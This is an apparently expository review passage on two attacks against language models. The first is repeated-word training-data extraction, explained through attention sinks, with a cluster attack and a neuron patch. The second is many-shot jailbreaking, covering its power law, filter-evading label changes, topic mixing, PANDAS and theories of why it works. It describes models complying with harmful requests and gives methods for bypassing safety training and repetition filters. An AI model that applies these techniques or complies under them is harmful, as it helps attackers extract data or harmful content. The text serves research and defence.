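| LLaMA 1 7B | 450 | 1 |
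| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 2 |

The OpenAI model in Nasr's test stopped repeating after about 250 tokens. That is lower than any figure in the table, and outsiders can't check whether the same kind of neuron was responsible.

### How repetition drowns out the prompt

Besides copies of a word, an attack prompt contains an instruction to repeat it and often a chat template. Yona and colleagues prove a theorem about this case, in which a fixed prefix of $k$ tokens is followed by $n$ copies of one token. As $n$ grows, the model's representation of the last copy converges to its representation of that token with no text before it.

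The proof for one layer is short. Let $v$ be the value vector of the repeated token, $v_j$ the value vectors of the prefix, and $\alpha_j$ the attention weights that the last copy gives to the prefix. All remaining weight falls on copies, so the attention output differs from $v$ by

$$\Big\|\sum_{j\le k}\alpha_j v_j+\Big(1-\sum_{j\le k}\alpha_j\Big)v-v\Big\| = \Big\|\sum_{j\le k}\alpha_j\,(v_j-v)\Big\| \le \frac{2rk\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

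Here $r$ is the length of the longest value vector and $\delta$ limits how far the match scores can differ. Both are fixed for a given model, so the difference shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Later layers cannot restore it, because a small enough change in a layer's input makes only a small change in its output.

When all match scores are equal, every token gets the same attention weight, so a prefix of $k$ tokens followed by $n$ repeated tokens gets $k/(k+n)$ of the total. A 10-token prefix gets 10/60, or 17%, after 50 repeats, 4% after 250, and about 1% after 1,000.

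The prefix loses attention more slowly when its tokens score higher than the copies. If each prefix token scores 3 points higher than a copy, it gets as much attention as $e^3$, or about 20, copies. The prefix then still gets 17% of the attention after 1,000 repeats, and its share falls to 1% only after nearly 20,000. The first-layer heads in Llama 2 favour tokens that differ from the current one, which may partly explain why the model needs so many repeats.

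The theorem describes the limit and does not predict how many repeats a real model needs. To see whether the effect appears at practical lengths, the team tested Llama 2 on four words, each repeated 500 times after a short prefix. The output of the first attention layer moved close to its output for the word alone. The theorem shows that the prompt, including the instruction to keep repeating, eventually stops influencing the prediction, but it doesn't determine what the model writes next.

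The result holds for models that encode position only in queries and keys. GPT-2 instead adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so no two copies are identical. Gu and colleagues gave several models 64 copies of one random token with nothing before them. The share of attention heads with a sink at the first token fell from 92% to zero in Llama 2 7B and from 99% to zero in Llama 3 8B, but only from 77% to 62% in GPT-2 XL.

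The disappearance of the sink is compatible with Yona and colleagues' finding that repetition creates sinks. Gu and colleagues prove that when a text consists of copies of one token, every position in a Llama-type model has the same internal state. All the copies have enlarged vectors, so attention spreads across them instead of concentrating on one.

### Tests in other models

Kiya and colleagues tested the central step of this account directly. In five open models, they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself. The share of heads for which it acted as a sink rose from under 1% to 84% in Llama 2 7B, from zero to 51% in Qwen2 7B and from zero to 47% in Pythia 1B. In Mistral 7B, it rose only from 4% to 15%. Intervening in just the first three layers produced at least 90% of the full effect, which fits a circuit located in the early layers.

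They then ran 64-token sequences that repeated a single token, some with a different token inserted near the start. Without the insertion, the vectors in Llama 3.2 3B were enlarged at every position. With it, the enlargement largely stopped at the inserted token, because later positions mixed two value vectors. The pattern was clear in three of the five models, weaker in Mistral and barely detectable in Pythia.

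Mixing may explain why only single-token words worked in the ChatGPT attack. Repeating a two-token word produces an alternating run, and attention over that run averages two different value vectors, however long it gets. The result may not resemble a token standing alone. Nobody has confirmed this in the OpenAI models, and Dropbox later succeeded with some two-token phrases, so the single-token rule has exceptions.

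The short value vectors of sink tokens may also explain how copying fails. Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Needs to Focus*, measured these vectors in Qwen3 4B. In an ordinary sentence, the first token's value vector had a length of 0.46, while those of later tokens ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. When the text was one repeated word, the vector at every position had a length of 0.46. An induction head that attends to such positions would receive little information about the word it is supposed to copy. This link between sinks and the end of the repetition is plausible, but none of these studies traced it.

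### The cluster attack

If the fault lies in how the first layer recognises a lone token, inputs other than exact repetition should also trigger it. Yona and colleagues found such inputs with what they call the cluster attack. In Llama 2, different first-layer heads mark different groups of tokens, and each head attends to tokens outside its own group. When the input contains only tokens from one group, even if they are all different, the head has nothing outside the group to attend to, and its output resembles its output for a first token.

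The researchers give two examples, each a pair of different words from one group. The model enlarges the vector of whatever token comes first, so the relevant measurement is the length of the second word's vector. It was 16.5 in one pair and 14.3 in the other, which they describe as far above the usual level for tokens that are not at the start.

A filter that searches for repeated words or phrases would find nothing in such an input. OpenAI had to widen its filter once already, after Dropbox's two-token phrases got past the original. Widening it again to stop cluster attacks would be harder, because the groups depend on each model's weights and have no obvious shared meaning. This also limits attackers, who need access to the weights to find the groups.

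It is not known how dangerous the attack is. The team did not measure how often it makes a model diverge or release training data, and enlarged vectors alone do not prove that either happens. The cluster attack shows that a filter for repetition misses some inputs that trigger the circuit, but it hasn't been shown to extract any data.

### Patching the sink neuron

Yona and colleagues used their account of the circuit to design a patch that changes the output of one neuron and requires no retraining. When the model reads a prompt, the patch records the sink neuron's value at the second token, where it is normally low. It then replaces the neuron's output with that value at every later position, including those of tokens the model generates. The neuron keeps its large value at the first token, so the model still has the sink it depends on, but no other token can become a sink through that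 neuron.

The patch should work against cluster attacks as well as repetition, since both act through the sink neurons. But it assumes that the second token is ordinary. If that token already triggered the neuron, the patch would copy the wrong value across the whole text.

The team checked whether the patch harmed three models on standard tests. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points.

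| Test | LLaMA 1 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag (everyday continuations) | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC (school science) | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

The researchers call these changes negligible. That is fair for the two Llama models, apart from the 1.83-point drop on TruthfulQA. Mistral's scores fell on all five tests, by an average of 0.7 points, which looks more like a small real decline than chance. The researchers did not report these tests for Llama 3, the newest of the four models in which they found sink neurons.

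The evidence that the patch works is much weaker than the evidence that it does little harm. It consists of a few sample outputs in which an unpatched model drifted into unrelated text while the patched one kept repeating the word. A convincing test would count how often each version diverges over hundreds of words and include cluster attacks. The patch also doesn't stop the prompt from losing its share of attention as the run grows, and the researchers acknowledge that transformers remain vulnerable to repetition for this reason.

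### What the sink account leaves unexplained

Yona and colleagues say they don't know how sinks lead to the release of training data. Their one example of apparent leakage is a passage about 3D printing that Pythia 12B wrote after a word had been repeated 50 times. The passage loosely paraphrases a website in the training data, with no long verbatim match, so it would fail the 50-token test that Nasr's team used. Pythia is also a poor choice for supporting the argument, because it is not among the four models in which Yona's team identified sink neurons, and a smaller Pythia model showed the weakest effect in the repetition experiments by Kiya and colleagues.

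The account is incomplete even for divergence. Repeating some words did not create sinks in Llama 2. This agrees with the earlier finding that some words rarely made ChatGPT diverge, but the circuit doesn't explain why those words are different. The first attention layer behaved this way only in Llama 2. The other models had sink neurons too, but they must detect the first token in some other way.

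*Retracing the Past* approaches the question of leakage from the model's predictions. Its researchers measured entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

$$H_t=-\sum_{u}p_{t,u}\log_2 p_{t,u}$$

where $p_{t,u}$ is the probability the model gives to token $u$ at position $t$. An entropy of 1 bit corresponds to a choice between two equally likely tokens, and 7 bits to a choice among 128.

Researchers gave 500 prompts to Llama 2 70B, each asking it to repeat a token. The model diverged in 78% of cases and kept repeating in the rest. Most of the divergent text was meaningless. When the model did produce memorised text, several high-entropy tokens came just before it. Entropy also rose in other outputs, but usually by less and for a shorter time. The researchers conclude that sustained uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of leakage.

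The paper has very little evidence for this conclusion in the case of repetition. In its main comparison, the repetition attack extracted verbatim training text from Llama 2 70B in one of 500 responses (0.2%). The paper's averages come from two other attacks and compare the five tokens before a memorised passage with the first five tokens of responses that contained no memorised passage.

| Attack | Before memorised text (bits) | Responses without memorised text (bits) |
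|---|---|---|
| Random tokens as the prompt | 6.64 | 6.10 |
| Fine-tuning, then Wikipedia snippets | 7.21 | 3.81 |

The gap for random tokens is small, equivalent to choosing among about 100 tokens instead of 69. The comparison is also uneven because it takes tokens from anywhere in one group of responses but only opening tokens from the other. A model's uncertainty may vary during a response for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

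More persuasive evidence comes from an experiment that deliberately raised the model's uncertainty, using prompts chosen to keep its entropy high. The share of responses containing verbatim training text rose from 10.8% with random tokens to 22.2% with these prompts in Llama 2 70B, and from 1.2% to 6.0% in OLMo 7B, a fully open model. The prompts may differ from random tokens in other ways, so this doesn't prove that entropy itself is the cause, but it shows that choosing prompts to raise uncertainty makes extraction more successful.

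The findings about sinks and entropy could describe two stages of one process. A model that has lost its prompt is in much the same position as one starting a new document. Many continuations are possible, so entropy should be high, and the model might settle on a passage it has memorised. No study has yet measured sinks and entropy in the same responses to see whether one leads to the other.

### Models designed to weaken sinks

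Several newer designs weaken or relocate attention sinks, mostly for efficiency, since enlarged vectors are hard to store at low numerical precision. These changes affect the same parts of the model that repetition disrupts. Kiya and colleagues mention two examples, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, but tested neither.

In gpt-oss, each head has a learned sink term, an extra number $b$ in the denominator of the softmax:

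$$A_{t,s}=\frac{\exp(z_{t,s})}{e^{b}+\sum_{r\le t}\exp(z_{t,r})}$$

where $z_{t,s}$ is the scaled match score. The term absorbs surplus weight, so the weights on actual tokens can sum to less than one. This changes the arithmetic of repetition. Suppose every copy has a score equal to $b$. The first copy then puts half its weight on itself, and the other half disappears into the sink term. The hundredth copy puts 100/101 of its weight on copies. The head's output is about twice as large there as at the first position, so the model could in principle tell a long run from a lone token. The convergence proof no longer applies as it stands, because it assumes that the weights on tokens sum to one. A prefix would still lose its share of attention as the run grew.

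Fu and colleagues have come closest to testing this, by comparing the attention patterns of five models on ordinary text and on one repeated token. Llama 2 and BLOOM lost their first-token sink under repetition, while gpt-oss kept it. They credit the learned terms with preserving small differences between identical tokens, but they did not check whether gpt-oss kept repeating the token correctly.

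A learned term doesn't always replace the original sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested one modelled on gpt-oss's. It absorbed much of the surplus attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. The final model omits the term, partly for that reason and partly because it added complexity.

Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, which multiplies a head's output by a learned gate. The head can still attend to the first token, but the gate can shut off its output, which reduces the need for a sink. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compared models with and without gating after inserting an end-of-sequence token at various points in a text. Gating cut the attention on the sink by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4, but the inserted token was still the strongest sink in 71–99% of tests, versus 88–95% without gating. If repetition works by acting like such a token,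 gating may weaken the effect without preventing it. Gating also seems unlikely to help the first layer distinguish the copies, since a gate that depends only on the current token has the same value for every copy.

No published study appears to have tested whether repeating a word makes gated models or models with learned sink terms diverge or release training data. Fu and colleagues designed an attention mechanism that cut the first token's average share of attention from 5.46% to 0.18% in small models, but they evaluated it on language tasks and long texts, not on repetition.

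## Many-shot jailbreaking and its power law

Unlike the repeated-word attack, many-shot jailbreaking depends on the model copying successfully. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then puts a real request at the end. Given enough examples, the model continues the pattern and answers the request.

Earlier versions of the attack used much shorter prompts. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) put up to 20 such exchanges before requests from AdvBench, a public set of about 500 harmful instructions. GPT-4 complied with 1% of the requests after five exchanges, 46% after ten and 81% after 20. Vicuna, a small open model, went from 1% with no exchanges to 87% with ten.

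The small models could not fit many more examples because their context windows, the amount of text a model can process at once, held 4,096 tokens. That was enough for 15 examples, or ten in Llama 2, which has a long system message. During 2023, the longest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million. Attackers could then supply hundreds of examples, and researchers could measure how attack success grew with the number of examples.

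### The attack and its first results

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) generated the fake exchanges with a model that had no safety training. They shuffled the exchanges, formatted them as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and sent it all to the target model as a single message. The basic version of the attack requires developer access, because the ChatGPT and Claude websites did not let users insert an invented conversation history.

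The team used three tests. The first used requests that break AI companies' usage policies. The second used yes-or-no questions that reveal traits such as psychopathy. In the third, users asked harmless questions and the examples taught the model to reply with insults. The table shows how often Claude 2.0, a model from 2023, gave a harmful response in the first test.

| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
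|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Anil and colleagues write that the attack on Claude 2.0 fails completely with five examples and works consistently with 256. "Consistently" best fits the insult test, where the success rate passed 50% at about eight examples and 90% at 256. With 205 examples, Claude 2.0 still refused most of the violent and hateful requests. But at that length, nearly 70,000 tokens, the success rate was rising in every category and had clearly slowed only in the discriminatory one.

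About 128 examples were enough to make all five models tested on the psychopathy questions (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) give the undesirable answer almost every time, so the weakness does not come from one company's training methods. However, this test is much easier for the attacker, because the model only has to answer yes or no. With 128 examples, Claude 2.0 gave the undesirable answer nearly 100% of the time on these questions, but only 29–65% of the time on harmful requests.

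Another part of the team repeated the attack with separate code on HarmBench, a public benchmark for jailbreaks. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of 200 requests to Claude 2.0. HarmBench's creators had tried other attacks on that model without access to its weights, and the best of these reached 2%. The team thinks 31% may be too low, since some categories had few distinct requests to use as examples.

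### The power law

Success rates are a poor measure when an attack rarely works. A test of 500 requests will probably record no successes whether the model complies once in 100,000 tries or once in 10,000, although the second model is ten times easier to attack. Anil and colleagues therefore also took harmful answers written in advance and measured their NLL, which is lower for more probable text. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law in the number of examples $n$:

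$$\mathrm{NLL}(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly additional examples help the attacker. The constant $C$ sets how high the curve starts, and $K$ is a floor that no number of examples can get below. When $K$ is zero, taking logarithms gives

$$\log \mathrm{NLL} = \log C - \alpha \log n$$

The power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Its slope is $-\alpha$ and its intercept is $\log C$, so researchers usually call a change in $C$ a change in the intercept.

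An example shows why the difference between intercept and exponent matters. Suppose $K=0$, $C=10$ and $\alpha=0.5$, and the attack succeeds once the NLL falls to 1, a probability of $e^{-1}$, or about 37%. Solving $10\,n^{-0.5}=1$ gives $n=10^2$, so the attacker needs 100 examples. The table shows the effect of changing one constant. Its last column assumes 340 tokens per example, roughly the average in the longest prompts that Anil's team used for harmful requests.

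| Invented case | Examples needed | Length of the prompt (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| $C=10$, $\alpha=0.5$, $K=0$ | 100 | 34,000 |
| $C$ doubled to 20 | 400 | 136,000 |
| $\alpha$ halved to 0.25 | 10,000 | 3.4 million |
| $K$ raised to 0.5 | 400 | 136,000 |
| $K$ raised to 1 | No number is enough | – |

In this example, doubling $C$ only delays the attack, and the benefit would disappear in a model with a larger context window. Halving $\alpha$ makes the attack too long for a million-token window. But the value of a higher intercept depends on the exponent, because doubling $C$ multiplies the number of examples the attack needs by $2^{1/\alpha}$, which is 4 when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and 1,024 when it is 0.1. So raising the intercept, which is mainly what safety training did in Anil's experiments, could be enough to protect a model with a limited window.

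NLL measures how unlikely one particular wording is, summed over all its tokens, so long answers have a high NLL even when the attack works. A lower NLL therefore does not translate directly into a success rate. On the harmful requests, Claude 2.0's NLL was still in the hundreds at 64 examples, so it was practically impossible for the model to produce that exact answer. Yet it gave some harmful answer to 14–37% of those requests. The invented example treats NLL as a probability of success, which is reasonable only for very short answers such as yes or no.

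The simple formula also fails when there are no examples, since it then gives an infinite NLL. Anil and colleagues got a closer fit on the psychopathy questions with

$$\mathrm{NLL}(n) = C\left(1+\frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha} + K$$

where $n_c$ is one more fitted constant. This starts at $C+K$ and behaves like the simple law once $n$ is much larger than $n_c$. The team acknowledges that it may fit better just because it has an extra constant to adjust.

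Anil and colleagues also tested the model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0 on six sets of harmless questions about logic, trivia and common sense. The NLL of the target answers again fell as a power law in the number of examples. They suspect that the attack relies on the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. If it does, removing the weakness could also remove a useful ability. But similar curves are only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because very different processes can produce power laws.

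*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer model from another company, Meta. Meta had trained the model specifically to resist long-context attacks.

### What changes the curve

Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family were easier to attack. They needed fewer examples to reach a given NLL, and their exponents were higher. This would be a serious problem for developers, because learning quickly from examples is part of what makes a larger model useful.

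However, the effect of model size on the exponent seems to vary with the task. For an older series of models with up to 52 billion parameters, Anil's team fitted a formula in which size changes only the floor, so the exponent is the same for every model. The formula described results well on two harmless tests (common misconceptions and school mathematics) but failed on the psychopathy questions.

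Changing the dialogue's format moved the intercept but hardly affected the slope. On the insult test, the team swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". If anything, these changes made the attack more effective, possibly because safety training had used only the standard labels. A filter that looks for the standard labels in a user's message would miss the altered versions.

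The labels seem to matter so little because the model infers from the dialogue who is speaking. The team found a direction in the residual stream that separates the user's label from the assistant's, then replaced both labels with unrelated words. Over the first few exchanges, the model's representation of each new word moved towards the role it stood for. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that a passage's style can outweigh its role tag.

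Someone seeking dangerous technical knowledge can't write accurate example answers about it, so they must use examples on other topics. When Anil's team asked Claude 2.0 for deceptive content, examples drawn only from the discrimination category failed, but a mix of examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples about deception. For most other categories of request, off-topic examples were less effective than on-topic ones, but success still rose with their number. The team speculates that a long and varied enough set of examples could work for almost any request.

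Variety appears to help less when the attacker already has relevant examples. In the HarmBench experiment, taking all the examples from the target's category improved the results, especially in shorter prompts. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found no consistent advantage for mixed topics over single ones in Llama and Qwen models. They suggest that their result may differ from Anil's because they took examples from public datasets, while Anil's team generated new ones.

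Attackers can also combine many-shot prompts with other jailbreaks. When Anil and colleagues added a simple jailbreak that sets the model's helpfulness against its safety training, the rate of harmful responses rose at every prompt length, so an attacker would need fewer examples. They also tested a string of tokens optimised to make compliance more likely. It had a large effect with no examples but a much smaller one in longer prompts, perhaps because the string's effect depended on its position in the text.

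Many-shot prompts also speed up attacks that rely on repeated attempts. The December 2024 post *best of n jailbreaking* describes an attack that samples responses to variations of a request until one succeeds. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this attack reached the same success rate 28 times faster with many-shot examples added.

### Results on later models

Anil's team briefed other AI companies on the attack, which gave them a chance to better prepare their later models. In *PANDAS*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025) tested five open models released between May and December 2024. The table shows their results for the ordinary many-shot attack on AdvBench, judged by a model trained to detect unsafe responses.

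| Model | No examples | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6% | 3.1% | 31.9% | 45.0% | 41.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 8.9% | 10.6% | 11.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 1.3% | 34.2% | 32.1% | 36.2% | 32.9% |
| openchat-3.6-8B | 25.2% | 43.7% | 48.1% | 50.8% | – |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0% | 1.0% | 3.3% | – | – |

The attack reached nearly its full effect on GLM-4 with eight examples, while Qwen-2.5 resisted most attempts even with 128. The dashes mark prompts too long for the model to handle.

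The attack's success rate on Llama-3.1 peaked at 64 examples and then fell. The drop was small, but it also appeared on the two other sets of requests the researchers used. They suggest that models of this size may retain less of a long context than larger ones, and that safety training against many-shot prompts of a particular length may have changed the shape of the curve. The peak doesn't directly contradict the power law, because Ma and colleagues measured success rates rather than NLL. Still, an attacker can't assume that a longer prompt will work better.

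The PANDAS attack edits the invented dialogue to reinforce the pattern of compliance and tunes the mix of topics to the request. With 64 examples, it raised success on AdvBench from 45% to 74% in Llama-3.1 and from 51% to 99% in openchat-3.6. In Llama-3.1, the success rate of PANDAS too fell at 128 examples, to 58%.

These figures make the attacks look more reliable than they are. Ma and colleagues tried each request three times and counted it as a success if any attempt worked, so a reported rate of 45% could mean that a single attempt works 15% to 45% of the time. For PANDAS, they also tried several placements of the edits and reported the best result.

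Measured success rates also depend on the choice of test and scoring method. A quarter of the HarmBench requests in the PANDAS study concerned copyright, and most models answered those. GLM-4 therefore had a success rate of 45% before the researchers added any examples, so its 69% with 128 examples is a poor measure of the attack. Scoring by the absence of refusal phrases is also unreliable. By that method, the ordinary attack succeeded on 35% of AdvBench requests to Qwen-2.5 at 128 examples, but the judge model rated only 11% of the responses unsafe. Many of the remaining responses were harmless text loosely related to the request.

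Most published success rates for the attack come from models released in 2023 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026. Researchers still treat it as a current threat. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (May 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues included both the ordinary attack and PANDAS in their tests on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. They also found that, in two smaller open models, the internal representation of a harmful request moved steadily closer to that of a harmless one as the number of examples grew from one to 16.

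### Harmful examples or sheer length

Adding examples to a many-shot prompt also makes it longer, and either change could weaken refusals. Kim and colleagues tried to separate the two by filling the context windows of Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 128,000 tokens of various material, then asking 50 clearly harmful questions.

Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and better in the Llama models. A single exchange repeated hundreds of times also worked, as did meaningless filler text. Kim and colleagues then compared sets of 128, 512 and 2,048 harmful examples, each set long enough to fill the same context window. Success depended mainly on prompt length and much less on the number of examples. They conclude that length is the main cause and that the attack does not need harmful content.

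The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. In the main runs, each prompt began with an instruction giving the model a malicious role, which is itself a jailbreak. With a neutral instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. The results show that a long context can make a model more likely to obey a malicious instruction, but not that filler text can replace harmful examples.

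Safety training could also explain why harmless examples did so well. When Kim and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B before its chat training, harmful examples raised the success rate and harmless ones did not. Chat training reversed the pattern. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 against many-shot jailbreaking, so the model may have learned to be more cautious after a series of harmful exchanges but not after harmless text. Kim's team calls for more research on the reversal.

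Anil's results on Claude 2.0 are also hard to explain by length alone. Examples about discrimination failed to produce deceptive content while a varied set of examples succeeded, but both should have worked if length were enough. Most plausibly, examples teach the model a pattern, length separately makes its refusals less reliable, and the relative strength of the two effects depends on the model.

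Prompt length alone has no consistent effect on refusals. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to the prompts of AI agents, and refusals became more common in some models and less common in others. Models with context windows of one to two million tokens also lost more than half their performance by 100,000 tokens, on both harmful and harmless tasks. An attacker who gets past a refusal with a very long prompt may therefore receive worse help.

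*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on long contexts and found that they generally refused harmful requests stated openly. They refused less often when they had to piece the request together from scattered fragments, particularly in longer contexts. More reasoning before answering improved refusals only to a limited extent. The final request in a many-shot prompt is normally explicit, which should favour the defender, but these tests did not include hundreds of examples of compliance.

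## Explanations of why more examples defeat safety training

The power law describes how many-shot jailbreaking grows stronger but does not explain why. Researchers have proposed four main explanations: attention heads average the examples, the examples act like temporary fine-tuning, the examples give the model evidence about who is speaking, or the examples draw attention away from the harmful request. Each explanation suggests a different target for a defence.

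### Heads that average the examples

In an appendix, Anil and colleagues use a toy model to show how a simple copying mechanism could produce a power law. The model's early layers gather the information in each example at that example's last token. In a middle layer, one attention head attends equally to all these last tokens and writes the average of their information into the final question. The remaining layers compute the answer from only the question and that average.

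The induction circuit is a special case of this design. When a model extends a run such as "a a a a", the previous-token head does the collecting and the induction head does the averaging. But the design is based on research into function vectors, so it describes function-vector heads at least as well. Evidence for the toy model would therefore not show which heads matter.

Averaging produces a power law for a statistical reason. If $v_i$ is what the head would write when attending only to example $i$, then with $n$ examples it writes

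$$h_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

Because the examples differ, this average fluctuates around a long-run value $v$, and its variance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Let $f$ be the probability that the attack succeeds and $x$ the model's representation of the question. The expected success rate is then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x+h_n)] \approx f(x+v) + \frac{c}{n}$$

where $c$ depends on how varied the examples are and how $f$ curves near the limit. Doubling the number of examples halves the distance to the limit, which is a power law with an exponent of −1. The model's NLL follows the same law unless the limiting probability is zero. The toy model doesn't determine the sign of $c$, however. Success rises with more examples only if $c$ is negative.

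The same head could also produce a power law through the start-of-sequence token, which receives some attention but contains no information about the examples. If the token receives as much attention as $k$ examples, its share of the attention with $n$ examples is $k/(n+k)$. The same arithmetic explains how a repeated word reduces the share of attention on the instruction before it. The expression $k/(n+k)$ also matches the formula that best fitted the psychopathy questions, but with the exponent fixed at one.

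Both mechanisms give a fixed exponent, but in the Claude 2.0 family the exponent grew with model size, which nothing in the toy model explains. The toy model also has no component that represents safety training, so it could explain why the examples' influence grows but not why that influence overcomes a refusal. Anil's team left testing the mechanisms to later work.

### Examples as temporary fine-tuning

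Chen and colleagues first measured how a model's internal representation of a harmful request drifts as harmful examples are added before it. They placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 examples before a fixed request and recorded the model's state at the last token. They plotted these states in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They computed these directions from ordinary harmful and harmless prompts with no examples before them.

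In both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the states for the request started among those for harmful prompts, which the models refuse. With 16 examples, they formed a separate cluster on the harmless side. The states for 2, 4 and 8 examples lay in order between the starting position and that cluster.

The team's explanation is that examples in a prompt act like fine-tuning that lasts for a single response. Part of the argument concerns the MLP. Suppose attention produces the vector $a$ for the request alone, and the context changes it by $\delta$. Multiplying the changed vector by the MLP's weight matrix $W$ gives the same result as keeping $a$ and editing the matrix:

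$$W(a+\delta) = (W+\Delta W)\,a, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{W\delta\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

Chen and colleagues use a token-by-token version of this. Each token in the context contributes a small temporary edit, which is larger the more the token changes the attention output.

This identity is exact, but it holds for any context, including a cake recipe or random words. It doesn't show that harmful examples have the same effect as training on them. For that, the team relies on a second equation:

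$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta Z(x)\,\nabla_\theta L_i$$

Here $L_i$ is the model's loss on the harmful answer in example $i$, and its gradient shows how training on that answer would change the weights $\theta$. The equation averages these changes over all the examples, scales the average by a step size $\eta$, and estimates how far the new weights would move $Z(x)$, the representation of the request.

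The equation is a first-order approximation, accurate only when the changes are small. The researchers acknowledge that it leaves out details of the architecture and of each model's safety training. A more basic weakness is that the derivation assumes its conclusion, because it defines the representation in context as the one the model would have after a step of gradient descent. It is still unknown whether a transformer reading harmful examples behaves this way.

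The equation also doesn't explain why more examples work better. Because it divides by $n$, 16 examples with similar gradients would move the request about as far as one. For more examples to move it further, the step size would have to grow with the number of examples, and the paper doesn't explain why it would.

The drift itself is better supported, but it is only a correlation. A two-dimensional plot discards most of the information in the model's state, and the team did not test whether moving the state back restored the refusal. They also did not check whether harmless examples of the same length caused a similar drift, which matters because Kim and colleagues found that harmless exchanges could also weaken Llama's refusals. SafeEnd, a defence based on this account, adds one example of a refusal. Its success is indirect support at best, because the other accounts also predict that such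 an example would help.

### Examples as evidence about the speaker

A model learns from text by many kinds of writers, and it predicts the next word better if it can infer what kind of writer wrote the text so far. Many examples of an assistant complying are evidence that the text comes from an assistant that complies. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* similarly describes the examples as showing an "assistant" persona behaving as the attacker wants.

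Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, put this idea into mathematical form. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved ($P_-$) and one well behaved ($P_+$):

$$P = w\,P_- + (1-w)\,P_+$$

The weight $w$ is the share of the badly behaved source before the model reads a prompt. Safety training makes $w$ small, but a prompt can raise it again. By Bayes' theorem, text that is more probable under $P_-$ shifts weight towards $P_-$. If each sentence adds $\beta$ to the log odds on average, then after $n$ sentences

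$$\log \frac{w_n}{1-w_n} = \log\frac{w}{1-w} + \beta n$$

If $w$ is one in a million and $\beta$ is 1, the two sources are equally likely after about 14 sentences. If further safety training cuts $w$ a thousandfold, to one in a billion, the attacker needs about 21 sentences, or about seven more.

Wolf and colleagues prove that for any $w$ above zero, some prompt can make the model behave like $P_-$. They also prove that a long enough harmful prompt can overcome a protective prompt placed before it. In tests on LLaMA models, they saw preliminary signs that safety training makes bad behaviour easier to distinguish from good, which would increase $\beta$ and so make each harmful sentence shift the model further towards $P_-$.

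The proof assumes the model is a fixed mixture and allows prompts of any length, whereas a real context window is limited. It shows that successful prompts exist but does not predict how quickly the success rate should rise over hundreds of examples.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, used Bayes' theorem to derive such a curve. In their formula, the probability of the next example after $n$ examples is

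$$p_n = \frac{\sum_m \rho_m\,P_m^{\kappa n+1}}{\sum_m \rho_m\,P_m^{\kappa n}}$$

where $\rho_m$ is the initial probability of task $m$, $P_m$ is the probability of an example under that task, and $\kappa$ is how much each example counts. As $n$ grows, the task that best predicts the examples dominates, even if its initial probability was low.

In the formula, safety training could make a harmful task less likely at the start (lower $\rho$) or damage the model's knowledge of how to perform it (lower $P$). Arora and colleagues used three personality tests and a set of many-shot prompts made from HarmBench to compare Llama 3.1 8B before and after chat training. Chat training lowered the initial probability of harmful behaviour, but enough examples still brought the estimated probability of the harmful task close to its maximum.

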